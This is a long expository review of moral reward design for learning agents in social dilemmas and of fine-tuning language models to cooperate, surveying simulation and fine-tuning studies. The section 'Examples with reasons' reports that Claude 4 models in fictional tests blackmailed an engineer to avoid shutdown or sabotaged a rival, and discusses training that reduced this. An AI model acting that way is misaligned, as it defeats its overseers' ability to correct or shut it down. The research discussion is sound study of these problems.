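The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents cooperated with each other in every run of all three games. Against a selfish learner in the prisoner's dilemma, these four types cooperated in every run while it defected. The equality agent was the only moral type to protect itself, ending in mutual defection with the selfish learner every time.

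| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner exploits one of the four cooperative types | 100% | 56–57% | up to 43% |
| Two selfish learners both defect | 100% | at most 25% | 36% |
| Two equality agents both defect | 50% | 40% | 48% |

Two equality agents defected together in half the runs of the prisoner's dilemma, and the reward helps explain why. In the early rounds, both players move mostly at random. Whether an equality agent cooperates or defects, it then scores 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, an average of 0.7. It has no reason to prefer either move in these rounds, so chance can decide which outcome the pair settles on. The same reward is harder to defend in chicken, because mutual defection gets a perfect score for equality even though it gives each player only 1, the worst outcome in the game.

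The equality agent also exploited the cooperative types in 15–20% of runs, although it would have scored higher by cooperating with them. In its last 20 moves against a utilitarian partner, it defected every time in 9% of runs and switched between the two moves in another 11%. Tennant and colleagues concluded that it had not finished learning, and when they extended the games to 50,000 rounds, it cooperated fully with utilitarian, deontological and kind partners. Two equality agents have no such reason to abandon mutual defection with more training, because it already gives them the highest possible score. In the 10,000-round games, the equality agent produced less equality than the other moral types did.

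The selfish learner did not always find its best strategy either. Against a fixed tit-for-tat program in the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to defect in every run. The discount factor was 0.9, and with these payoffs, cooperating with tit for tat is better whenever that factor is above 1/2. Steady cooperation would have been worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, compared with 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 for steady defection.

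Something similar may have happened in the other two games. Against a partner who moves at random, a selfish player averages 3 in both chicken and the stag hunt, whether it cooperates or defects. Against a partner who reliably cooperates, it does better to defect in chicken and to cooperate in the stag hunt, earning 5 instead of 4 in each case. The selfish learner found the better move in little more than half the runs of either game. Yet when its partner in the stag hunt was a fixed cooperator, which never went through a random phase, it learned to cooperate every time. So the percentages for these games partly reflect how the agents learned, and I would not read them as measurements of how much selfish agents cooperate.

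The amount of early exploration also mattered. When agents made only 5% of their moves at random from the start, pairs of utilitarian agents ended up in each of the four possible outcomes about a quarter of the time. Pairs of deontological agents and pairs of kind agents still learned to cooperate. Their rewards depend less on what the partner is doing at that moment, which probably makes those rewards easier to learn from.

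### Replacing the payoff or adding to it

The moral agents in the 2023 study receive the game's payoff only where it enters the formula for their moral reward. This makes the effect of each reward easy to see, but it also helps explain why the agents are so easy to exploit. When a selfish learner defects on a kind agent, the kind agent's payoff drops from 3 to 1, but its reward stays at 5. A utilitarian agent's reward drops from 6 to 5 in the same situation, and defecting in return would lower it to 4.

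A designer could add the moral reward to the payoff instead. Suppose an agent receives the sum of the two, with the same numbers as before. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the types would then come apart:

- The kind agent would still always cooperate, because the bonus of 5 outweighs the single point it gains by defecting.
- The utilitarian agent would be exactly indifferent. It would get 9 from either move against a cooperator and 6 from either move against a defector.
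- The equality agent would always defect, since its moral reward never varies by more than 0.6.
- The deontological agent would cooperate after a cooperative move by its partner, where defecting gains one point and costs five. After a defection it would defect, because nothing now offsets the extra point.

The last of these is tit for tat. Adding the payoff back would supply the missing half of the norm by giving a deontological agent a reason to stop cooperating with a steady defector. A learner that looks more than one round ahead might behave differently, so this needs testing. Tennant and colleagues suggest studying mixtures of selfish and moral rewards to make moral agents more robust. The designer would then have to choose the weights, which can determine whether the agent cooperates at all, as the results for the utilitarian and equality agents show.

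The mixed agent shows how hard this is to predict. With equal weights on equality and kindness, it behaved almost exactly like the kind agent. Against a defector, cooperating earns it 1 − 0.6β and defecting earns β, so it should start defecting once β passes 0.625. In the simulations, it did so only when β was above 0.8. This may again be because of the random phase. Against a random partner, equality favours neither move and kindness favours cooperation, so at any β below 1 the agent first learns to cooperate and then has to unlearn it.

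### Moral types that choose their partners

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) let agents choose their partners, so they could avoid each other, as agents in fixed pairs cannot. Sixteen agents played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the cap game. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent looked at the last move of all the others, picked a partner and played one round. The agents used small neural networks instead of the table, one for choosing partners and one for making moves.

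The researchers kept the selfish type and the four moral types that each follow a single principle, and added an antisocial opposite for each of the four. One opposite tries to minimize the total payoff, and another tries to maximize inequality. A third receives a reward of 5 whenever it defects, and the fourth receives 5 when it defects on a player who has just cooperated. Each of the nine populations had eight agents of one type and one agent of each other type, and the researchers ran each population 20 times.

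Cooperation was highest in the two populations where most agents were either utilitarian or kind, reaching around 70% by the end. In both, eleven of the sixteen agents, or 69%, belonged to the four prosocial types. The one selfish agent in the mostly utilitarian population cooperated only about 10% of the time late in training. A moral majority therefore seems to have raised cooperation mainly by cooperating itself, rather than by getting the other agents to cooperate.

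The selfish agent cooperated much more, close to 40% of the time, when most of the others were equality agents, even though these agents also cooperated only about 40% of the time. An equality agent is rewarded for matching its partner, but it can predict the partner's next move only from the last one. If it expects the partner to repeat that move, it will copy it, as tit for tat does, and a selfish partner then has something to gain by cooperating. The researchers did not test this explanation.

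The deontological agents cooperated almost all the time, yet they preferred to play with the agents most likely to defect on them. Tennant and colleagues explain this by the penalty for defecting on a player who has just cooperated, which an agent cannot incur if it never meets a cooperator. The agents always made 5% of their game moves at random, and half of those were defections. A deontological agent could therefore expect to lose at least 2.5% of the penalty of 5, or 0.125, per round with a partner who had just cooperated, and nothing with a defector. Its own payoff did not count toward its reward, so even this small difference made exploiters more attractive.

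In the population with a deontological majority, overall cooperation settled at about 60%, and two antisocial types did especially well: the one that minimizes the total payoff and the one rewarded for every defection. The deontological agents earned the lowest payoffs of any type, though they often scored highly on their own moral reward. Gauthier's constrained maximizers gain by dealing with each other and turning exploiters away. The deontological agents could have done the same, but they learned from their reward to do the opposite. Their norm was also too narrow for a world with partner choice, because it covered how an agent treats a cooperator but not whether the agent should seek one.

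Across the populations, prosocial agents generally earned less in the game than selfish and antisocial ones. A designer who, like Danielson, wants moral agents to survive among others would have to solve this problem first. But mixing types may have benefits. According to Tennant and colleagues, Kevin McKee and colleagues found in 2020 that agents with varied social preferences learned more general and successful strategies when they trained together. Populations of altruists earned more in total but divided their earnings less equally.

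### Partner choice among selfish learners

Partner choice can also lead agents with no moral reward to cooperate. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi showed this in 2020 with a population of selfish learners. Cooperators attracted more partners, so agents benefited from cooperating. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) worked out mathematically when this happens.

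In their model, each agent cooperates with some fixed probability until learning changes it. It plays a short series of rounds and stays with its partner only if both have just cooperated. Otherwise it gets a new partner at random. Cooperation gives the other player a benefit b and costs the cooperator c. Suppose a series has two rounds. An agent that defects in the first will meet a random partner in the second, who cooperates with the population's average probability, m. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, and a partner who has just cooperated is likely to be more cooperative than average. If s is the average of the squared probabilities, the chance of meeting cooperation in the second round is now

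s + (1 − m) × m = m + (s − m²).

The term in brackets is the variance of the probabilities. First-round cooperation therefore brings an expected gain of b times the variance. Cooperating costs c in each of the two rounds, so learning moves towards cooperation on average when

b × variance > 2c.

Suppose half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The variance in cooperation rates is 0.16, and an agent that cooperates in the first round raises its chance of meeting cooperation in the second from 50% to 66%. If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is zero and cooperating in the first round doesn't raise this chance, because a new partner is as likely to cooperate as the old one. Cooperation under this rule therefore requires agents that cooperate at different rates.

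Russell and colleagues proved that defection takes over if agents always stay with their partners or always switch. In the two-round case, staying only when both have defected promotes cooperation just as well as staying with cooperators, because it keeps defectors paired with each other. In simulations with 1,000 agents and 30 runs, both rules split the population into a group of cooperators and a group of defectors. When all agents started at 50%, a higher learning rate made their strategies drift apart, which created the variety needed for a cooperative group to form.

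More information about partners can reduce cooperation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) studied 32 selfish deep-learning agents in a prisoner's dilemma where the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost. The agents chose partners for 200,000 rounds, and the researchers ran each version 20 times. When agents saw one past move and their opponent's identity, mutual cooperation made up less than 30% of final interactions. When they saw the identity and the last five or ten moves, the share was above 50%, which was not significantly different from the versions without identities.

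Son and colleagues explain that an agent that knows its opponent's identity can exploit those who always cooperate and avoid those who retaliate. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator also needed to distinguish these two types and did so by reading their code, whereas the selfish agents in this study learned to do so from experience. In a separate experiment without partner choice, the researchers placed agents on networks and matched them at random with their neighbours. Dense networks often ended with more than 80% mutual defection. Cooperation survived better where agents had few neighbours and were many links away from most other agents.

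### Punishment that pays the punisher

An agent that cannot leave a bad partner may still be able to punish it. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) studies punishment in groups of five selfish learners, who played 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. Depending on the version, agents could punish their own partner after each round (direct punishment), a player in someone else's game (third-party punishment), or either. In some versions they could also choose partners by reputation. Cooperating and punishing defectors improved an agent's reputation, while defecting and punishing cooperators damaged it. The researchers ran each version 20 times.

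An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. If the target was a defector, the punisher received 7 points in one scheme, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2. When punishing defectors brought a net loss, no population learned to punish or to cooperate, even if punishers could gain a better reputation and attract partners. All populations learned to cooperate when it brought a net gain.

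This difference shows how much the result depended on the 5 extra points. Like Gauthier's narrow compliers, agents that punish defectors at a loss to themselves provide a public good, and each would rather leave the punishing to others. A bounty on defectors removes this difficulty by making punishment profitable, but someone then has to provide the bounty and determine who counts as a defector, both of which the environment did in the simulation.

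The kinds of punishment also differed in their effects on cooperation and total reward. With direct punishment, agents at first often punished cooperators, and widespread cooperation began only around episode 350. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation, and the two kinds together led to the most. But groups with only direct punishment ended up with the highest total reward, especially if they could also choose partners, because they eventually punished least. Groups with both kinds had the lowest total, so a designer who measured only how often agents cooperated would have ranked the arrangement with the lowest reward first.

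### Virtues in a simulated commons

The 2023 study defined virtue as a bonus for kindness or equality. In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) tried to build agents with something closer to character. His agents live in BridgeWorld, which has five islands. Each day they cross a bridge from the central island to look for food, which grows on only one of the other four. They fall into the water on one crossing in ten. Agents can ask others where the food is, beg for food, or call for rescue, and the others can lie, refuse or ignore them.

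Each agent has three virtues: courage, generosity and honesty. Each virtue is a number between −1 and +1, with deficiency at one end and excess at the other, following Aristotle's idea of virtue as a mean. The number determines how the agent responds. For instance, the agent attempts a rescue if its courage is greater than the strength of the current, which is also between −1 and +1. After each response, the agent strengthens or weakens the virtue according to what it values. Stenseke compared agents that valued their own survival, praise and blame from others, or a hybrid of selfish and selfless aims.

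He ran populations of 100 agents for 1,000 days and repeated each experiment ten times. On his measure of the death rate, the results were:

| What agents valued | Death rate |
|---|---|
| Their own survival | 3.04 |
| Nothing (no learning) | 2.45 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 |
| Selfish and selfless aims combined | 1.84 |

In Stenseke's simulations, agents that learned to look after themselves died most often, which is the tragedy of the commons in the paper's title. Agents that learned from praise and blame did only slightly better than agents that did not learn. According to Stenseke, this was because praise encouraged reckless rescues and excessive generosity in a harsh environment, while selection removed the most self-sacrificing agents from the population that did not learn.

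The rules for rescues show why praise can go wrong. A rescue succeeds with probability (1 − s)/2, where s is the strength of the current, and if it fails, both agents drown. An attempt is therefore more likely to save a life than to lose an extra one only when s is below zero. For a single potential rescuer, the best level of courage is exactly 0, halfway between the extremes. An agent with courage 1 attempts every rescue, and others praise it for every attempt. But half of its attempts save a life and half lose an extra one, so on average it does no more good than an agent that never tries.

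Stenseke also let agents copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same values, as people might learn from a moral exemplar. This lowered the death rate of the hybrid agents slightly, to 1.80, but raised that of the selfish agents to 4.08. Imitation spreads whatever the agents already count as success. All 100 agents in each population valued the same thing, so the experiment did not test whether hybrid agents could live alongside selfish ones.

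One could object that this approach is really consequentialist, because outcomes guide the training. Stenseke replies that outcomes shape the agent's character during learning, and that this character then produces its actions. That description fits BridgeWorld, but it also fits most reinforcement learning, where rewards shape a policy that then selects the actions. Deciding which learned policies count as character would require a further test.

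In their critique *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), Ghasemi and Crowley argue that fixed rules fail in ambiguous or changing situations, and that a single reward hides conflicts between values and encourages agents to game it. They regard a virtue as a disposition that persists when partners or incentives change, so they propose testing agents by swapping their partners or reversing their incentives and checking which dispositions remain. They report no experiments. The 2023 study did not include such a test, since each agent learned against one partner and its results came from that same match.

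The kind agent would probably pass, because its reward doesn't depend on its partner or the payoffs. It would also keep cooperating with a selfish learner indefinitely. So the test could identify stable dispositions, but designers would need another way to tell whether a disposition is sensible.

Ghasemi and Crowley discuss a method for making dispositions more stable, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent departs from a template of virtuous behaviour. They also recommend keeping separate scores for separate values. But a reward minus a penalty is still a single number, and they ask whether reinforcement learning can avoid reducing values to one number.

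### Small worlds with visible payoffs

An agent in the 2023 study distinguishes four situations and has two possible moves in each, so its table holds eight numbers and it can end up with one of only sixteen fixed rules. In the 2024 study, an agent sees only its partner's last move, so it has only Howard's four ways of responding. These agents can't learn to forgive a single lapse after a long record of cooperation, as the Bayesian Reciprocator does, because they have no access to that record. They also have a move that always counts as cooperation. The kindness reward would be much harder to define in a game like Gathering, where no single action is cooperative.

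The range of opponents was also small. Most were other learners from the same short list of types, and none tried to find and exploit the weaknesses of a particular moral reward. Still, comparing several moral rewards in one setting is more than most of the field has done. Vishwanath and colleagues found that research groups rarely share test settings and usually compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics instead of with a different ethical approach.

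The utilitarian and equality rewards also require the agent to know its partner's payoff, on the same scale as its own. In a matrix game the designer can supply it, but elsewhere an agent would have to estimate it. The equality formula is also sensitive to how payoffs are measured. If every payoff in the 2023 prisoner's dilemma were 10 points higher, the players would face the same choice, but the equality score for exploitation would rise from 0.4 to 0.88. With the payoffs that Son and colleagues used, exploitation gives one player 0.3 and the other −0.3, so the formula divides by zero. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, a paper from October 2026, addresses cooperation among agents that cannot observe each other's rewards.

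## Fine-tuning language models to cooperate

The learners in those simulations began with no knowledge and received only a few numbers as input. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text, including much about fairness, promises and the prisoner's dilemma. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, more specific task. Researchers hope that a model that learns to cooperate in a simple game will also behave better in situations it wasn't trained for.

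### Rewards and worked examples

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and choosing one based on those probabilities. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights. In fine-tuning by example, the designer supplies complete replies and training makes them more probable. In fine-tuning by reward, the model writes its own replies, a formula or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

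Training by reward alone could ruin the model's language, since any string of words that scores well would do. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the manual of a software library for this kind of training, describes the usual safeguard. The library keeps a copy of the original model and subtracts a penalty when the new model's probabilities move away from the copy's:

reward = score − weight × (log of new probability − log of old probability).

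At the library's starting weight of 0.2, the penalty for raising a reply's probability from 50% to 99% is about 0.14 points, which is too small to preserve a habit when the alternative scores a full point more.

### Moral rewards for a small model

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues used the moral rewards from their earlier simulations to fine-tune Gemma2-2b, a small Google model. The model received a description of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and answered with a move. The moves had neutral names, so the model could not simply rely on associations it had already learned for the words "cooperate" and "defect". It trained for 1,000 episodes, either against a fixed tit-for-tat program or against another language model that was also learning.

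The researchers compared four rewards:

- the model's own payoff;
- the sum of both players' payoffs (utilitarian);
- a penalty for defecting on a player who cooperated in the previous round (deontological);
- the model's own payoff together with that penalty.

The fourth reward is the combination that, by the arithmetic of the previous section, turns the deontological agent into tit for tat.

The moral rewards worked on the game itself, even for a model that had first trained on its own payoff and learned to defect. When the researchers switched it to a moral reward, it could unlearn the selfish strategy. Tennant and colleagues suggest using the method to correct models that misbehave, provided the designer has access to the weights. The experiment tested a simple version of that task, since the selfish habit was recent and narrow, and unlearning it meant changing which of two words the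 model preferred. A habit learned from many kinds of text and many tasks may be harder to remove.

### Why the selfish model defected on tit for tat

The selfishly trained model learned to defect against tit for tat. This looks like a mistake, because a patient player does better by cooperating. The selfish learner in the 2023 simulations did the same, probably because of its long phase of random moves.

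For the language model, the training method offers a simpler explanation. Each of the four rewards depends on one round and, at most, the move before it. The Hugging Face library, which the researchers used for training, takes one score for each pair of prompt and reply. Its discount factor spreads that score over the words within a reply, not over later replies. The score for a move in round five therefore does not reflect how tit for tat responds in round six unless the designer adds later payoffs, which the reward formulas do not include.

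So the model was playing a repeated game but learning from a series of single rounds. In a single round, defecting always earns a higher reward, and the selfish model learned to defect. Its defection is not evidence about whether language models can give up immediate reward for a larger reward later.

The same feature makes the moral results more interesting. A program that cooperates with tit for tat may do so only because this raises its future payoffs, which is why Danielson insisted on games played once. These models could not have learned to cooperate for that reason, because their score for each round did not include future payoffs. The utilitarian model learned to give up a point in the round being scored.

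### What carried over to other games

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to four other games: the stag hunt, chicken, Bach or Stravinsky (two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers) and a coordination game in which both players do best by "defecting". They measured moral regret, the difference between the highest moral reward a model could have received and the moral reward it received. They report that, by this measure, the deontological training carried over better than the utilitarian training.

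The utilitarian model kept cooperating even where this lowered the total payoff. For example, if mutual defection gives each player 4, mutual cooperation gives each 1, and a mismatch gives both nothing, two cooperators get a total of 2 when they could have had 8. A utilitarian should switch to defection in this game, and the regret from not switching is the difference of 6.

But the comparison favours the deontological model. Its norm forbids defecting on a cooperator whatever the payoffs, so a model that had only learned to always cooperate would have no deontological regret in any game, even while both players lost 3 points a round in the coordination game. Lower regret here can mean that the norm is easier to satisfy by habit rather than that the model has understood it better.

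Some of the games could not have shown whether the utilitarian model was cooperating out of habit either. With the payoffs used earlier for chicken and the stag hunt, cooperating gives the higher combined payoff whatever the other player does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A model that maximizes the combined payoff therefore makes the same moves in all three games as a model that always cooperates. In the game where the two would choose differently, the utilitarian model kept cooperating.

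A further test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two action names used in training, the models behaved differently. A model that relied only on the payoffs would have kept choosing the same action under its new name. These models had apparently tied some of what they learned to the names themselves, which were neutral before training.

The two failures may have a common cause. In a coordination game with neutral names, the worse move is "cooperation" only because the designers call it that. The payoffs don't mark it as cooperative, so a model could recognize it only by its name or its place in the description. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar on a larger scale. They trained agents in over 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250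 unfamiliar environments, where salient features drove what the agents pursued. An action name that earns points 1,000 times is also a highly salient feature.

### The agent that asks what would happen if everyone did it

Fine-tuning by example lets the designer include reasoning as well as moves in the training data. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They first told the model in its instructions that it was selfish or moral. Both versions cooperated often, and the payoffs had little effect on their choices, so the researchers turned to training.

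They made two versions. One learned from the choices of a purely selfish agent, and the other from those of *homo moralis*, a type that the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull described in 2013. *Homo moralis* gives some weight to Immanuel Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Its utility is

(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player acted likewise,

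where κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the moral question.

Let Bill be such an agent in the cap game, and let b be the chance that Rose cooperates. If Bill cooperates, his ordinary expected payoff is 3b, and he would get 3 if Rose did the same. If he defects, the two numbers are 1 + 3b and 1. His utilities are therefore

- cooperate: (1 − κ) × 3b + 3κ
- defect: (1 − κ) × (1 + 3b) + κ

The terms with b cancel, so cooperating gives Bill 3κ − 1 more utility than defecting. He cooperates whenever κ is above 1/3, even if he knows Rose will defect, so in this game *homo moralis* is as easy to exploit as the kind agent of the previous section.

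This changes when the players move in turn. Lu and colleagues used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move and each player is equally likely to go first. A strategy must now specify what to do when moving first, after cooperation, and after defection. Suppose Bill plans to cooperate first and to return cooperation. If everyone followed his plan, nobody would defect first, so his reply to a defection would not affect the moral part of his utility. It would affect only the selfish part, which is higher if he defects, so an agent who asks what would happen if everyone did the same is a conditional cooperator.

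An agent that asks Kant's question in this form does not always cooperate, however. In one test game, a player gets 90 for exploiting the other player, 45 for mutual cooperation, 15 for mutual defection and 10 for being exploited. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each player would get 10 half the time and 90 the other half, an average of 50. Universal cooperation gives only 45, so by this test the agent should exploit a player who moves first.

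### Four hundred worked examples

Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5 and generated 400 examples for each type of agent. Every example had its own payoffs, chosen at random between 0 and 100, and showed the calculation step by step before the answer. The calculations required a belief about whether the other player would cooperate, which they based on the cooperation rates of 112 people in an earlier experiment. They filtered four fifths of the examples, keeping only cases where the intended type would choose differently from all the alternatives, such as an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality.

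They then tested both versions 50 times on six sets of payoffs in each of three games. In the trust game, the first player can invest with the second, who can return a fair share or keep everything. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes a division of 100 points, and if the second refuses, both get only 10.

| | Selfish training | Moral training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates when moving first | 100% | 98% |
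| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after cooperation | 0% | 89% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates after defection | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invests | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns a fair share | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal offer | 56% | 49% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the moral version behaved much like *homo moralis*. It cooperated first, returned cooperation and punished defection in nearly every case. In the game where universal cooperation pays only 45, it returned cooperation just 32% of the time. Untrained GPT-4o returned it in 90% of runs of that game and almost always in the others, so the training made the model's choices depend more on the payoffs.

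The selfish version is less convincing. It cooperated as first mover with all six sets of payoffs, but given the beliefs from its training, cooperating was the better move for only one set. Lu and colleagues suspect that the filter caused this, because it had kept many payoffs for which a selfish player should cooperate first. The model seems to have learned the usual answer better than the calculation behind it, even though all 400 examples showed the calculation.

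This is clearer in the other games. A player who has just received an investment in the trust game faces the same choice as a second mover in the prisoner's dilemma whose partner has cooperated. Both can take the larger amount and leave the other player with the worst payoff, or take the smaller amount and share. The selfish version never shared in the prisoner's dilemma but shared 55% of the time in the trust game, even though only the story around the choice had changed.

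In the ultimatum game, both versions should accept every offer. Even the worst offer gives the second player 15 points, while refusing gives 10, and *Homo moralis* has no reason to refuse either, since everyone would be worse off if everyone refused. Yet the selfish version always refused the offer of 15, and the moral version accepted it 2% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore moved GPT-4o's response to this offer further from both of the preferences it was meant to teach, since the model had accepted it just over half the time before training.

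Lu and colleagues interpret their results more favourably, as showing that a small set of examples can give a model distinct and interpretable preferences. The two versions did behave differently outside the games. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both approved of cars that save the most lives. As one would expect from their utilities, the selfish version became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be riding in it, while the moral version stayed just as willing.

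A second application, in which two sellers set prices repeatedly, is harder to reconcile with the theory. When the instructions nudged sellers towards collusion, the moral version charged less than the selfish version or GPT-4o without fine-tuning. When the instructions were competitive, it charged well below the normal competitive price. This is good for customers, but the formula for *homo moralis* includes only the two players, not their customers. If Bill sells caps and considers what he would earn if Rose charged the same price, he would earn most at the monopoly price, so giving weight to that consideration should have raised prices. The moral version may have drawn on a broader idea of decency that GPT-4o already had, which would be welcome, but the 400 examples did not teach it.

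### From moves to dilemmas in words

Testing a model on one matrix game after another doesn't show whether what it learned would carry over to problems in ordinary language. An and Du (2026) make this criticism of Tennant and colleagues' study in *MoralReason*, arguing that the study's training and test games were too similar to prove much. An and Du's own training used moral dilemmas instead of games, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again. Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic, had labelled each option by whether a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would choose it.

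An and Du fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for each theory, using 119 dilemmas where the theories disagree. A copy gained 3 points for choosing the option its theory favours and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also gained 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that was on a list associated with the theory, up to a limit of 2 points. The limit keeps vocabulary from outweighing the choice, because the favoured option scores 4 points more than the other.

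On 50 new dilemmas whose prompts mentioned no theory, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics produced no improvement. An and Du think this was because the base model already leaned toward virtue ethics, with a score of 0.586.

An and Du calculate these scores by taking the share of dilemmas that the model decided according to each theory and applying a formula that makes the three scores add up to 1 and magnifies the differences between them. A score as high as 0.964 is possible only if the magnification is so strong that the base model's apparent preference for virtue ethics, 0.586 against 0.207, reflects a gap of less than a quarter in the underlying shares. An and Du also report each copy's best result on the test dilemmas at any point during training. The deontological copy peaked halfway through and then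 got worse, so someone choosing when to stop training without seeing the test results would probably have ended up with a lower score.

Some of what the model learned applied to dilemmas it had not seen, but these came from the same collection, had the same two-option format and carried labels from the same source. Learning to predict which option Claude would call utilitarian is different from behaving like a utilitarian when nobody has laid out the options.

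### When training on games reduces harm elsewhere

*Pedagogical Games*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that training carried over to much less similar tasks. The model trained only on numerical games with no moral language, and the tests used interactive environments unrelated in content to those games. Training with moral rewards reduced harmful actions in these environments by up to 35%.

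The reduction appeared only when the model had trained on repeated public goods games, not on two-player reciprocity games. The complexity of the training environment also had to match the model's ability. These negative results make the positive one more believable, because if any extra training had made the model more cautious, or if any moral reward had been enough, the two-player games should have worked too.

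We can only guess why models learn something from training in groups that they don't learn in pairs. In a pair, a model can do well by responding to its partner's last move, so tit for tat is all it needs to learn. That rule is useless in an environment without a partner who cooperates or defects. In a public goods game, contributing benefits several players at once and withholding punishes them all, so a model has more to gain from learning to consider its effect on everyone. This explanation is worth testing by varying only the size of the group.

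The 35% reduction was the best result across the conditions, and about two thirds of the harmful actions remained. A designer would also want to know whether the model still did its job as well as before, because a model can avoid harmful actions by doing less of everything.

### Examples with reasons

Anthropic's researchers faced the same problem in practice. In tests with fictional scenarios, the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a rival's work to reach a goal. These tests raise the question of which moral training carries over to situations unlike the training data, although the scenarios are not social dilemmas.

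In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first wrote thousands of scenarios similar to the tests and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 replies in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

Next they tried quite different data, conversations in which a user faces a moral dilemma and asks the assistant for advice, so the assistant never has to act itself. About 3 million tokens (words and word pieces) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests. The advice-trained model also did better on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour.

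The quality of the replies mattered more than any other part of the training method. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

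This suggests that Tennant and colleagues' models may have learned so narrowly because their replies consisted of a single action name, with no room for a reason. But the lack of reasons can't be the whole explanation, since Lu and colleagues' examples contained full calculations and the selfish version still failed to apply them in the trust game. Those examples all came from one kind of game, whereas Anthropic's conversations covered many kinds of problem. Kutasov and colleagues also found that variety helped, even when it came only from adding descriptions of tools the model didn't need.

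The models also had different starting points. Claude had already received a great deal of moral training, and it misbehaved more in these tests when the AI in the story had another name. Kutasov and colleagues think their training works partly by bringing out a character the model has already learned. Gemma2-2b probably had much less of a character to bring out, so the method might do little for a small model that has to learn to cooperate from scratch.

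### Choosing a test that a habit would fail

Kutasov and colleagues point out that training a model on scenarios similar to a test lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour without much affecting misbehaviour elsewhere, so the designer loses a warning sign and gains little safety. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

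Even in an environment very different from its training environment, a model can pass a test because it has learned to refuse, to act less or to choose whatever sounds kind. A test of whether it has learned a particular principle therefore needs a case where the principle and these likely habits lead to different actions.

A small change to the cap game would be enough to test the utilitarian model. The payoff for exploiting a cooperator would rise from 4 to 7, and the other payoffs would stay the same. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but exploitation would now produce a total of 7, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. A model that had learned to maximize the total would defect when it expected Rose to cooperate and cooperate when it expected her to defect. A habit of cooperating would not produce this pattern, and tit for tat would produce the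 reverse.

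## Tests of how language models behave in social dilemmas

Most people who use a language model as an agent don't train it further, so researchers also test finished models by describing a social dilemma to them and recording what they do. The results often conflict. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of runs of the prisoner's dilemma in one study and in about 8% of rounds in another. Much of the difference comes from how researchers design the tests.

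### What goes into a test

The researcher starts by giving the model the rules in a prompt and asking for a move. The prompt may set a goal, such as earning as many points as possible, or leave the goal open. It may present the payoffs as bare numbers or put them in a story, such as one about two companies. The researcher may also rename the moves to keep the model from simply repeating material about a famous game from its training data.

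The model can play against a scripted opponent or other language models. A scripted opponent that always makes the same move shows how the model treats cooperators and defectors, but it doesn't respond to the model's moves. Other language models do respond, but if all the players are copies of one model, steady cooperation may mean that they respond well to each other or only that they all tend to cooperate whatever the others do.

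A model doesn't retain earlier queries, so in a repeated game the researcher's program has to put the history into every prompt. Some tests include all earlier rounds and others only the last few. It also matters whether the prompt identifies the last round. At the end the researcher computes a score, which may be the share of cooperative moves, the points earned or how often a group reached its target.

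### Moral stories with a price

In May 2025, *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* introduced MoralSim, a test that puts the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game into business stories. In one story, two partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In another, two rival AI companies decide whether to protect their users' privacy. In the third, two rivals sell a household cleaner advertised as safe for the environment, and each can save money by making it less safe. MoralSim also includes a neutral version without moral content.

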